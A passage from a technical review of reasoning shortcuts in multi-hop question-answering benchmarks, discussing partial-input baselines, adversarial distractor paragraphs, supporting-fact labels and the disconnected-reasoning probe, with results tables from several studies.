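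MuSiQue's single-paragraph score is about half that of the others, but the dataset is also harder for systems that see the full input. The best of these had an F1 of 49.8 on MuSiQue and 79.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Reading more than one paragraph therefore added about 18 points on MuSiQue and 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A low single-paragraph score can mean that a dataset blocks the shortcut or that its questions are difficult, and only comparing it with the full-input score can help tell which.

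### Withholding text from large language models

All the readers above learned from the benchmark's own training questions. A large language model also has knowledge from elsewhere, so its score when a paragraph is withheld reflects its memory as well as the dataset. *ReaRAG* (2025) tested models on questions without any text. GLM-4-32B matched the reference answer exactly for 28.0% of HotpotQA questions and 1.0% of MuSiQue questions. A more lenient accuracy measure gave 40.0% and 6.5%.

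Comparison questions are especially easy to answer this way because guessing helps. In *HopWeaver* (2025), which presents a method for generating multi-hop questions, GPT-4o scored 69.0% exact match (EM) on 100 generated comparison questions without any documents and 94.0% with the gold documents. On bridge questions, it scored 29.0% without documents and 51.0% with the gold documents.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at questions where the model was given too little text to settle the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 35% to 62% of these correctly, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers think most of these correct answers came from memory, and they also found lucky guesses on yes/no questions. Sometimes the text contained one hop and the model knew the other, as when a question asks which role an actress played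 in a sitcom and the text names the actress but not the role.

Entity-type matching has not disappeared either. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) asked a language model which county the racing driver Mark Dismore was born in, giving it only a paragraph about the city of Greenfield, Indiana. The model correctly answered "Hancock County". When they asked for Dismore's place of birth, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the county in the paragraph without connecting Dismore to Greenfield. This single example doesn't show how often current models do this. To measure that, researchers have to delete one hop at a time and compare the answers with those for the full context, as Tao and colleagues did in 2026.

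### What a partial-input score cannot show

A system that could answer a question from one paragraph may still use both when it has them. The single-paragraph score of 67.08 shows how well a system could do on HotpotQA in 2019 using single paragraphs, but not how a system that scored 69.76 reached its answers.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on natural language inference. They took examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input and rewrote the rest so that the correct label changed. On most kinds of change, a RoBERTa model trained on the full input gave the new label in about three quarters of cases or more, but on one kind it did so in only 42%. Although its training data contained the shortcut, the model had learned to use the whole input. *Measuring and Improving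 Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), however, covers more tasks and finds that whether models trained on full inputs rely on such shortcuts depends on the task and the data. Multi-hop systems would need to be tested directly to establish whether either result holds for HotpotQA.

A low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is sound either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes inference examples in which two words, one in each sentence, together encode the correct label. A model that saw only one sentence could not do better than chance, while a model that saw both could read off the label without understanding either. Multi-hop datasets can have the same weakness. A system may need both gold paragraphs for a full score yet judge each one separately, and a test that shows it only one paragraph will not detect this.

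## Word matching and adversarial documents

Withholding a paragraph shows whether a system could answer without it, but not how the system uses the full context. Another test leaves all the evidence in place and adds a misleading document. A system that follows the chain of facts should ignore this document, while one that relies on word matching may take its answer from it.

### Finding the answer by its wording

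One HotpotQA question asks what the father of Kasper Schmeichel was voted to be by the IFFHS, a federation of football statisticians, in 1992. The intended first hop leads from Kasper to his father, Peter Schmeichel, and the second leads from Peter to the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper". Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* that a reader can skip the first hop and look for a sentence with "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", because no distractor describes a similar award for anyone else.

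In the word-matching shortcut, the sentence with the answer repeats so much of the question that a system can find it without the first hop. Entity-type matching relies instead on the kind of answer the question asks for. Jiang and Bansal advise question writers to keep the last step of a question unspecific, and they give the *Kiss and Tell* question as a good example. Its last step, "What government position", offers few words to match, but the question is still open to entity-type matching.

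Estimates of how common word matching is depend heavily on the definition. Jiang and Bansal read 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA's development set and found the shortcut in 26. Ho and colleagues (2023) used an automatic test instead:

1. Take the five words on each side of the answer and remove stopwords such as "the" and "in". Call the remaining set S.
2. Let O be the words in S that also occur in the question.
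3. Count the question as having the shortcut if O contains at least two words and |O| / |S| is at least 0.65.

They chose the two thresholds after labelling 40 examples by hand. The test flagged 151 of the 715 bridge questions (21%) in the small HotpotQA subset they used for their first-sentence experiments, but only 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. They did not apply it to comparison questions, where they saw little word matching.

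The difference between 52% and 21% is too large to be explained by the small sample of 50. The automatic test is stricter, as another HotpotQA question shows. The question asks for the location of the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The answer, Mumbai, is in the paragraph on Tata Consultancy Services, and Jiang and Bansal count this as a shortcut because no distractor contains the word "headquarter". After step 1, six words remain around "Mumbai": "business", "solutions", "company", "headquartered", "Maharashtra" and "subsidiary". The question shares two of them, a ratio of 0.33, so the automatic test would not flag it. The test also ignores the distractors, although a matching sentence is only a shortcut if no other paragraph matches equally well.

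The low figure for 2WikiMultiHopQA probably comes from its templates. A question about who founded the company that distributed *La La Land* describes the second hop with only one word, "founded", so there are few words to match.

### How to build a misleading document

To find out whether models use the shortcut, Jiang and Bansal wrote a procedure called AddDoc. It gives a word matcher a second place to find an answer while leaving the true answer valid. For the question about Sachin Warrier, it works like this:

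1. The program copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer, the one on Tata Consultancy Services.
2. It changes the answer. For each word, it looks for a substitute among the ten closest words in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses are near one another. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". In a longer answer only one word changes, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender". If GloVe offers nothing suitable, the program picks a random answer from the dataset.
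3. It changes the title. With only the city altered, the copy would claim that Warrier's employer is based in Delhi, and the question would have two valid answers. The program therefore replaces the company's name with a random title from the dataset, "Valencia Street Circuit". If the copy mentions the title of the other gold paragraph, the program replaces that too.
4. It adds a real paragraph with the title "Valencia Street Circuit". Otherwise, a model trained on such data could learn to ignore any document whose title appears nowhere else in the context.

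Each new document replaces a distractor. The context now describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, headquartered in Delhi. A system that looks for "headquartered" finds two cities, but only Mumbai is the headquarters of the company that employed Warrier.

Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples by hand and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one. They left comparison questions, about 21% of the development set, unchanged. They report exact match (EM) because a fake answer often shares words with the true one and would get partial credit under F1. For example, "World's Best Defender" would get an F1 of 0.67 on the goalkeeper question.

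### How far the scores fell

The main test added four misleading documents for each gold paragraph that contained the answer. Jiang and Bansal ran it on a version of the 2018 HotpotQA baseline and on a two-step model of their own. The two-step model has a control unit, which decides at each step i how much weight w to give each word s of the question. The weights add up to 1, and the unit combines the word vectors u into a summary that guides the reading of the context:

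- c(i) = Σ w(i,s) × u(s), summed over all question words s

The model can focus on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" in the first step and "voted by the IFFHS in 1992" in the second. During training, it must also find the bridge entity after the first step. The team trained both models with and without supporting facts, first on the ordinary training set and then on that set plus a sample of altered examples (adversarial training). The table shows exact match (EM) scores.

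| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered test | Adversarial training, ordinary test | Adversarial training, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Baseline with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step model with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

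The baseline lost 15.65 points, or 37% of its score. If its scores on the unchanged comparison questions stayed the same, it lost about 20 points on bridge questions. Training on supporting facts reduced the drop to 9.12 points, perhaps because the model then also had to find the first-hop evidence.

On the altered test, the two-step model scored 8 points higher than the plain baseline but less than 1 point higher than the baseline trained on supporting facts. When the two-step model was also trained on supporting facts, it scored 32.30, slightly below that baseline's 34.00. Most of its gain over the plain baseline did not come from the control unit, since it still scored 32.46 without that unit. Without the training to find the bridge entity, it scored 31.80. These results are weak evidence that reading the question in two steps keeps a model from relying on word matching.

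Adversarial training restored 11 of the 15.65 points the baseline had lost, and it removed the loss entirely for the models with supporting facts. Among those models, the two-step version beat the baseline by about 2 points on the altered test, but even that baseline scored higher on the altered test than it had on the ordinary test after ordinary training.

The models may have recovered because they learned to check the first hop, or because they learned to recognize documents made by AddDoc. Jiang and Bansal found that placing the misleading documents at the start made almost no difference, and that increasing their number from four to eight lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Since the same program made all of these documents, these results can't rule out that the models learned to recognize its output. The harder distractors of Min and colleagues raised the same problem.

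The attack failed on some questions because they need only one paragraph. One such question is who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The paragraph on *The Babadook* identifies it as Kent's debut and names its producers, so no added document can force a reader to use the other gold paragraph without contradicting the true answer.

### False chains for language models

AddDoc has little effect on large language models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three of them on the first 2,000 altered questions, and F1 did not fall for any of them. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

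This does not show that the models follow the chain. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, Bhuiya and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B the full question and each of its two steps. When it answered the full question correctly, it still got at least one step wrong about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly half for earlier fine-tuned models. It also failed on 25% of the full questions despite getting both steps right. Memory could also help explain its resistance to AddDoc, because a model that has read about Tata Consultancy Services in training is less likely to be misled about the company's headquarters.

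Bhuiya and colleagues suspected that AddDoc's documents were too easy to dismiss because nothing connects them to the rest of the context, so they built complete false chains of two paragraphs each. One HotpotQA question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games.

1. They split the question into its steps, using sub-questions that people had checked for an earlier study. The first asks for the arena, and the second asks for its capacity.
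2. A program finds a detail that it can change without changing what the question asks for. Here it picks "home".
3. It replaces the detail. For a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type. For an ordinary word, the language model RoBERTa proposes alternatives, and the program keeps one that is plausible but different in meaning. "Home" becomes "playoff".
4. GPT-4 writes a paragraph answering each altered step. In the first, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. In the second, the Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators.

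The fake paragraphs replace distractors, and the question stays the same. The answer is still in the paragraph on the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, where the team played its home games. To find it, a model has to distinguish "home" from "playoff".

The table shows F1 for four language models and for Longformer, a smaller model fine-tuned on HotpotQA. The last two columns give the rounded loss in F1 points, one for fake paragraphs that form a chain and the other for fake paragraphs that come from different false questions and so don't connect.

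| Model | Original | With fake paragraphs | Relative drop | Loss, connected | Loss, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 26% | 15 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 21% | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 29% | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 32% | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 24% | 18 | 23 |

Adding more fake paragraphs lowered scores further. With four, GPT-3.5's score fell from 78.5 to 43.1, the largest drop in the study. GPT-4, which had helped write the paragraphs, was more robust. On 250 questions, its score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

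Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that misleading reasoning paths are a particular problem for language models. The last two columns support this only in part. Llama-2-13B's score fell twice as much when the paragraphs were connected, but Mixtral's fell 17 points even when they weren't, and for GPT-3.5 the connection made almost no difference. The two columns also come from different questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. Most of the loss seems to come from paragraphs that nearly match the question, whether or not they are connected.

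A false chain can also mislead a model that combines facts but checks them carelessly, which is a different weakness from skipping a hop. Another question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The correct answer is Adam Dawes, who remade *Spy Hunter*. One fake paragraph describes a 1983 game called *Road Blaster* by Atari, and the other credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". Reaching that answer by reading requires connecting the two fake paragraphs, so GPT-4 may well have made both hops but missed that the question names Bally Midway.

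### Counterfactual chains with traps

A model can still answer from memory when the documents contain false chains. Yun and colleagues' dataset *CRiT-QA* (2026) combines false chains with invented facts. It starts from MuSiQue questions, which come with a list of steps and the answer to each.

1. A language model turns the steps into a chain of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
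2. It replaces every object with a fictional one and carries the change through the chain, so that the invented answer to one step becomes the subject of the next. The question itself stays the same.
3. It rewrites the gold paragraphs to fit the invented chain, which gives the question a new correct answer.
4. For a question with N hops, it writes N distractor chains. The first leaves the correct chain at hop 1, the second at hop 2, and so on. Their objects have the same type as the correct ones, so a person replaces a person and a date replaces a date.
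5. It writes a short paragraph for each distractor hop and adds it to the context.

For an N-hop question, a false chain that leaves the correct one at hop j can add N − j + 1 false hops, so the number of distractor paragraphs can reach N(N + 1)/2. That is 3 for a two-hop question, 6 for three hops and 10 for four. Because the false chains begin at different hops, a model that checks only the first or only the last step can still follow one of them.

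All ten models that Yun and colleagues tested scored lower on *CRiT-QA* than on MuSiQue, by 7 to 18 points of exact match (EM). GPT-4o scored 39.59 on CRiT-QA and 47.66 on MuSiQue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.25 and 54.86. The MuSiQue scores seem to come from a setting where models saw only the gold paragraphs, since they are identical to the results in that setting for the two models with a detailed breakdown. If so, the comparison combines the effect of the invented facts with the effect of adding many distractors to the context.

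The breakdown separates these two changes. The table shows EM.

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Invented gold paragraphs | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Invented gold paragraphs and distractor chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| No paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yun and colleagues report two scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full dataset, 47.74 and 44.27. The lower score is more likely to be right, because the model scored 44.89 on two-hop questions, 45.13 on three-hop questions and 40.74 on four-hop questions, and no average of these can reach 47.74. If so, the distractor chains lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points rather than 3.1.

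With either figure, most of the loss came from the invented facts, before any trap was present. The models may have answered some of the original questions from memory or preferred their own knowledge to the text, or the rewritten paragraphs may be harder to follow. The scores of zero without paragraphs don't help decide between these explanations, because no model could recall an answer that was invented for the test. A score for the original questions without paragraphs would help. The counterfactual edits may also leave traces that a model can exploit, a risk that Yun and colleagues acknowledge.

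Every model scored lowest on four-hop questions. GPT-4o's EM fell from 43.84 with two hops to 31.85 with four, and LLaMA-3-8B's fell from 20.88 to 7.41. Questions with more hops have longer chains and more traps, so either or both could explain the drop.

### Shortcut, distraction or odd text

In their 2022 survey, Ho and colleagues call poor performance on adversarial or unfamiliar data the most important side effect of shortcuts. Poor performance on such data may also have other causes. A model might follow the intended reasoning chain in an ordinary context but lose track of it when several paragraphs look alike, or it might fail on text that no person would write.

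Misleading text can lower scores even on questions that don't require multiple hops, so a drop doesn't by itself show that a model was skipping hops. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) added distracting passages to the documents retrieved for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with passages that contradicted the evidence and to 24.56% with adversarial ones. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't show that models are using shortcuts either. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends tests that most current models struggle with. Such tests help researchers choose where to look for weaknesses, but a test can be difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

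Odd text can also make a test too easy. AddDoc's fake paragraphs, with oddities such as a company named after a racing circuit, did not lower the scores of Llama-2 and Mixtral. The same models lost 8 to 16 points when Bhuiya and colleagues used only fake paragraphs for the second hop, the setting closest to AddDoc. These paragraphs were fluent text from GPT-4 that differed from the question in small details, which may be why they lowered scores more.

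Human answers can help check whether the altered questions are still fair. Bhuiya and colleagues gave five people 49 altered questions with four or five possible answers each. Average accuracy was 70.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. They conclude that the fake paragraphs don't affect people, but the study does not establish this because participants saw only the relevant sentences rather than ten paragraphs, and nobody answered the unaltered questions for comparison. The study is better evidence that the true answers remained valid, since the team found a real contradiction in only one of the five questions that two participants had marked as contradictory.

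The wrong answers are more informative than the size of the drop, because a model lured by the planted text should take its errors from that text, while a merely confused model should make scattered errors. In the failures of Jiang and Bansal's baseline, 96.3% of the wrong answers overlapped with a misleading document. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the model chose the start and end of an answer separately and sometimes marked a passage that ran across several documents. Tao and colleagues used a stricter count on *REALHOP*, which also plants competing chains. Depending on the model, 64.3% to 69.5% of the wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a planted chain. The planted text does mislead models, but this doesn't establish how they answered the original questions, since a model may have followed the chain when there was only one and picked the wrong one when there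 were two.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) placed either related documents or, as a control, randomly chosen ones between the two gold documents of two-hop questions. Both lowered the scores, but related documents lowered them more. The loss from random documents measures the effect of extra text, so only the additional loss from related documents can be due to resemblance.

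For word matching, a good design would need several such comparisons on the same questions:

- **Same writer, no match.** The control paragraphs come from the same program or language model and have the same length and topic, but lack the question's distinctive words. The difference from the misleading paragraphs is the effect of the matching words.
- **Same facts, new text.** The language model rewrites the gold paragraphs without changing any fact. A loss here comes from the rewriting, and researchers can subtract it from the loss with invented facts. *CRiT-QA* lacks this condition.
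- **Questions with and without the shortcut.** If models rely on word matching, misleading documents should hurt most on questions where the answer's sentence repeats the question. General distraction should affect both groups about equally.

The last comparison needs no new text, because the test of Ho and colleagues already sorts the questions. On their HotpotQA subset, it would compare 151 flagged questions with 564 others, and a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. The full development set has about eight times as many bridge questions, so much smaller differences could be detected there. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, with only 56 flagged questions, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be chance.

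## What supporting-fact labels can and cannot show

Researchers add misleading documents to test indirectly which text a model relied on. HotpotQA also offers a direct check, because a system has to output its evidence along with its answer. Yang and colleagues had crowd workers mark the supporting facts so that models could learn which sentences matter and researchers could test how well a model explains its answers, by comparing the sentences it marks with those the workers marked. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, so a high rank looked like proof that a system had reached the right answers for the right reasons.

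The labels point to useful sentences. The 2018 baseline's answer F1 on the development set was 58.28 when it was given all ten paragraphs, 63.58 with only the two gold paragraphs, and 66.98 with only the supporting facts. But a system can find these sentences without working out how they relate to each other.

### A separate decision for each sentence

In the baseline, a classifier gives each sentence s a probability p(s) of being a supporting fact. With y(s) = 1 for a labelled sentence and 0 for any other, training minimizes this sum over all sentences:

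- L = −Σ [y(s) × log p(s) + (1 − y(s)) × log(1 − p(s))]

Each term contains one sentence and its own label, so no term links two sentences. For the question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, the supporting facts are sentences 3 and 5. Sentence 3 names the earl's father, and a reader needs that name to know that sentence 5, about the father's parents, is relevant. The labels {3, 5} don't record this dependence. A system that marked sentence 3 because it follows the earl's name and sentence 5 because it contains "son of" would get full marks. The baseline's earlier layers let information pass between sentences, so a system may well connect the two, but its score is the same either way.

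Sentence-level labels are also too coarse, because a sentence can contain more than the reasoning needs. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) illustrate this in *R4C* with the Mother Love Bone question. Its first supporting fact states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second statement is part of the reasoning, so a system can mark the sentence correctly by relying on the statement about the album. The line between necessary and unnecessary sentences is also unclear. The workers marked the sentence that introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle, although the question already names the band and doesn't ask where it came from. Trivedi and colleagues found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy for their own test and used the gold paragraphs instead.

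### The right sentences with the wrong answer

Marking the right sentences is only loosely linked to answering correctly, so it does not establish that a system has understood them. Quark, the sentence-scoring system of Groeneveld and colleagues, found exactly the right supporting facts for 65.9% of the questions it answered correctly and for 50.9% of those it got wrong.

The baseline that Ho and colleagues trained for 2WikiMultiHopQA in 2020 shows no link at all across question types. These are its F1 scores on the test set:

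| Question type | Supporting facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 49.45 | 62.60 |
| Compositional | 57.44 | 59.94 |
| Comparison | 65.02 | 27.86 |
| Bridge-comparison | 89.16 | 20.45 |

The model gave less accurate answers on the question types where it identified supporting facts more accurately. In a comparison question, it can mark the two sentences that give the dates of birth but must still work out which date is earlier, and the sentence labels don't cover that step.

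In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined the outputs of two HotpotQA models by hand. They found that the models used some sentences for their answers without marking them as supporting facts ("silent facts") and marked others that had nothing to do with their answers ("unused facts"). In one example, the model gave the right answer and got a supporting-fact F1 of 0.5 without marking the sentence that contains the answer.

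One study measured the mismatch between a model's answers and the sentences it marked as evidence in two ways, neither of which needs human labels. It counted how often the answer lay outside the marked sentences, and how often the answer changed when up to four marked sentences were removed from the context. The study compared a 2019 improvement on the HotpotQA baseline with two changes of its own. The first, the "Select & Forget" model, marks sentences and then blanks out all the others before it looks for the answer. The second adds a training penalty for combinations such as a right answer with the wrong evidence.

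| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Answer outside marked sentences | Answer changed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 63.76 | 79.34 | 11.55% | 77.06% |
| Select & Forget | 59.99 | 80.07 | 1.53% | 86.05% |
| Extra penalty | 63.56 | 75.60 | 6.89% | 81.69% |
| Both | 60.60 | 77.53 | 1.01% | 84.58% |

The 2019 model gave the same answer to 23% of the questions after the sentences it had offered as its explanation were removed. Supporting-fact F1 does not measure this. The model with the extra penalty has the lowest supporting-fact F1 of the four, although its answers depend more on the marked sentences than the 2019 model's do.

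Schuff and colleagues also showed 40 people the answers and marked sentences for 25 questions and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. People judged the two changed models more accurately than the 2019 model. The model that most often misled people ranked first by answer F1 but last by both the removal test and the location of the answer. This is weak support for the new measures, because three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

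### The disconnected-reasoning probe

In 2019, models that saw only one paragraph or sentence at a time scored well on HotpotQA, which showed that a system could do so without combining facts. Trivedi and colleagues studied how much ordinary multi-hop models, which see the whole context, also answer without combining facts. They call a model's reasoning disconnected if it judges parts of the evidence independently and merely puts the results together.

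Let Q be the question, C the context and F the set of supporting facts in C. A model M meets their condition, called DiRe for "disconnected reasoning", if someone can split F into two non-empty parts F1 and F2, with no fact in both, so that:

- combine( M(Q, C without F2), M(Q, C without F1) ) = the correct output

The outputs of the two runs must be combined trivially, so that the combining step can't do any reasoning for the model. The final answer is the one the model is more confident in, and the final supporting facts are all the sentences or paragraphs it marked in either run.

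The probe turns this condition into a measurement:

1. Split the supporting facts into two parts.
2. Remove one part from the context and run the model. Put that part back, remove the other one and run the model again.
3. Combine the two outputs and score the result as usual, for example by F1.
4. If there are more than two supporting facts, repeat this for every possible split and keep the highest score. With n facts there are 2^(n−1) − 1 splits, which makes 1 for two facts, 3 for three and 7 for four.
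5. For each question, take the lower of this score and the model's score on the ordinary context. This is the part credited to disconnected reasoning, and the rest is credited to reasoning over several facts.

Step 4 matters for long chains because a model might connect the first two facts of a three-hop question but find the third without using the other two. Only the split that separates the third fact from the other two reveals this. Step 5 ensures that a model gets no credit in the probe for questions it normally gets wrong.

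Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. One fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A careful reader takes the year from the first fact and uses it to find the second, while a careless reader looks separately for a sentence about the Cold War and a sentence about a country becoming independent. The table uses invented confidence values to show what the probe would record for the careless reader.

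| Context | Answer | Confidence | Facts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Cold War fact | India | 0.9 | India's independence |
| Without the fact on India | another country | 0.2 | Start of the Cold War |
| Combined | India | | Both |

The combined output is completely correct, although the model never saw 1947 twice in the same context. The probe counts the whole score for this question as disconnected reasoning.

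The context also includes a sentence that mentions a war that began in 1950. If the model marked that sentence too when the Cold War fact was missing, the combined set would have three facts, two of them correct. Its precision would be 2/3, its recall 1 and its F1 0.80, so the probe would count 0.80 as disconnected reasoning and 0.20 as connecting the facts.

### How much of the scores survived

Trivedi and colleagues removed whole gold paragraphs from HotpotQA contexts, so each question has two facts and only one way to split them. They tested a new implementation of the 2018 baseline and XLNet-Base, a pretrained language model from 2019. Neither model had seen a context with a gold paragraph missing, so the researchers also tested versions trained briefly on 1% or 5% of the probe's data, with nearly the same results.

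XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 and kept 54.4 of those points under the probe. That left 17.5 points for reasoning over both paragraphs, about the same as for the much simpler baseline. Across all the measures, including supporting facts and joint scores, the points left for such reasoning ranged from 10.5 to 21.6. XLNet's supporting-sentence F1 was 83.9, so at least 62 of those points came from marking sentences in contexts with half the evidence missing.

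The gains from better models were mostly of the same kind. XLNet scored 14 points higher than the baseline on the joint measure of answers and gold paragraphs, but only 3 of those points remained after the probe. So in 2020, a rising leaderboard score on HotpotQA was poor evidence of progress in multi-hop reasoning.

The team also trained XLNet on the probe's own data, in which each context lacks one gold paragraph, to see how well a model could do if it learned to work this way. It reached an answer F1 of 59.8 and a supporting-fact F1 of 75.7 for sentences and 91.2 for paragraphs. That is 83% of its ordinary test score for answers and 90% for supporting sentences. The supporting-fact labels, which were supposed to prove the reasoning, were thus easier to get right without that reasoning than the answers were.

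Trivedi and colleagues checked the probe on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. This model can't connect paragraphs, so its entire score should count as disconnected reasoning, and the probe's result matched this almost exactly. The check is less demanding than it sounds, because such a model rates a paragraph the same whatever else is in the context. Picking the more confident of its two answers therefore returns its original answer.

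The 54.4 figure probably overestimates what XLNet did with the full context. When one paragraph is missing, a model may make a guess that it would not have made otherwise. In the Cold War example, even a careful reader would answer "India" without the Cold War fact if no other country in the context became independent. Guessing also helps on comparison questions, where a model that compares dates correctly will still pick the right name about half the time when one date is missing. Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the development set, so these guesses can account for no more than about 10 of the 54 points. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that the probe is unfair to a model that has already learned the missing fact. This mattered little for a small model in 2020, but it matters a great deal for current language models, on which Tao and colleagues have since run deletion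 tests.

The probe also misses some shortcuts, because it detects only reasoning that can be split into independent parts. If a model links two facts through a superficial cue, such as a shared name, its reasoning still passes as connected.

### Contexts that lack evidence

If a fact is removed, a model that doesn't connect facts will treat the remaining ones as before. Trivedi and colleagues used this to build a harder test from the same data. If the Cold War fact is missing, a model that looks for the start of any war will pick the one in 1950 and still answer "India", even though 1950 and 1947 don't match. A model that checks the connection should detect that a fact is missing.

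Their transformation replaces each HotpotQA question with three versions:

| Context | Required output |
|---|---|
| Without gold paragraph 1 | "insufficient" |
| Without gold paragraph 2 | "insufficient" |
| Without a random distractor | "sufficient", with the answer and the supporting facts |

Each context has nine paragraphs, so a model can't tell the versions apart by length. A model that gets any of the three sufficiency labels wrong scores zero on the question, and otherwise it gets its usual score on the complete context. A model that always answers "sufficient" or always answers "insufficient" therefore scores zero.

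A model could still take a shortcut on the new test by checking for each gold paragraph separately, so the new test has its own probe. XLNet, trained for that probe, reached an answer F1 of 40.7, compared with 59.8 on the original dataset. On the other measures, the score attainable by disconnected reasoning fell by 12 to 26 points. The transformation also reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's misleading documents did. On the combined measure of answers and supporting sentences, XLNet's disconnected score was 47 with those documents, 36 with the transformation and 33 with both.

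Ordinary scores fell too, by about 18 points of exact match for XLNet. The drop could have come simply from requiring the model to get three things right instead of one. To test that, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a random distractor from each and required a correct answer on all three, and scores barely changed. A distractor might also contain the same fact as the removed paragraph, which would make the "insufficient" label wrong. For example, one question asks whether Greg Costikyan and the drummer John Dolmayan have the same profession, and a distractor about the band System of a Down also lists Dolmayan as its drummer. Crowd workers found such substitutes in 2 of 115 cases, which the team estimates would lower a human reader's score by about 6 points.

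Models that never connect evidence across paragraphs can still score on the transformed test. The one-paragraph version of XLNet labeled a context "sufficient" if more than one paragraph looked like evidence. It scored 44.1 on the new test, down from 67.4 on the original. The full XLNet, when trained on the probes, scored 40.7 and 59.8, so those lower scores are not the upper limit for a system that doesn't connect evidence. The counting rule works because HotpotQA's gold paragraphs often look relevant to the question on their own. Requiring a model to detect missing evidence helps only to the extent that the missing piece is hard to recognize by itself.

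*FactCG* (2025) applies a similar test outside question answering, to models that check claims against a document. It compares sets of sentences that are just sufficient to settle a claim with sets that lack some of the evidence.

### Training without sentence labels

Human evidence labels are expensive, and most datasets lack them. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) had a model produce the labels instead. Their method still uses HotpotQA's labels for gold paragraphs, but not its sentence labels.

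For contexts without enough evidence, they took the sentence containing the answer on its own, the same sentence with irrelevant paragraphs, or one gold paragraph with one distractor. All of these contain the answer but not the full reason for it. Contexts with enough evidence are harder to make, because the program has to find out which sentences matter:

1. Start with a set E that holds only the sentence with the answer.
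2. For each other sentence s in the gold paragraphs, measure how confident the model is in the correct answer A when it sees only E and s, and how confident it is when it sees everything except E and s.
3. Add the sentence with the largest difference, P(A | E and s) − P(A | everything except E and s).
4. Stop after five rounds, or earlier if no sentence improves the full score, which also takes the model's confidence before the addition into account.

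The method assumes that the model's confidence rises when an important sentence is added and falls when it is removed. On the training set, the method found 87% of the sentences that human workers had labelled, and 61% of the sentences it chose were among the labelled ones. Because it selects the sentences the model relies on, it produces poor labels when the model relies on shortcuts. When Lee and colleagues ran it on a reader trained on single paragraphs, it found only 64% of the labelled sentences, compared with 87% on their own model.

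Penalizing the model for being confident on contexts with too little evidence also made it less confident when the evidence was complete. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second output layer to answer from insufficient evidence, so that it relied on shortcuts, and trained the main output layer to give different probabilities from the second layer on those contexts.

The result was tested on HotpotQA's development set and on a challenge set made up of the 1,653 of its questions on which a single-paragraph reader scored zero. All models in the table use RoBERTa. The last two rows use sentences that the system selected itself.

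| Model | Input | Development set F1 | Challenge set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-paragraph reader | One paragraph | 68.65 | 0.0 |
| Single-paragraph reader | Two paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| Their model | One paragraph | 32.61 | 19.81 |
| Their model | Two paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| Their model without evidence training | Selected sentences | 66.42 | 40.75 |
| Their full model | Selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |

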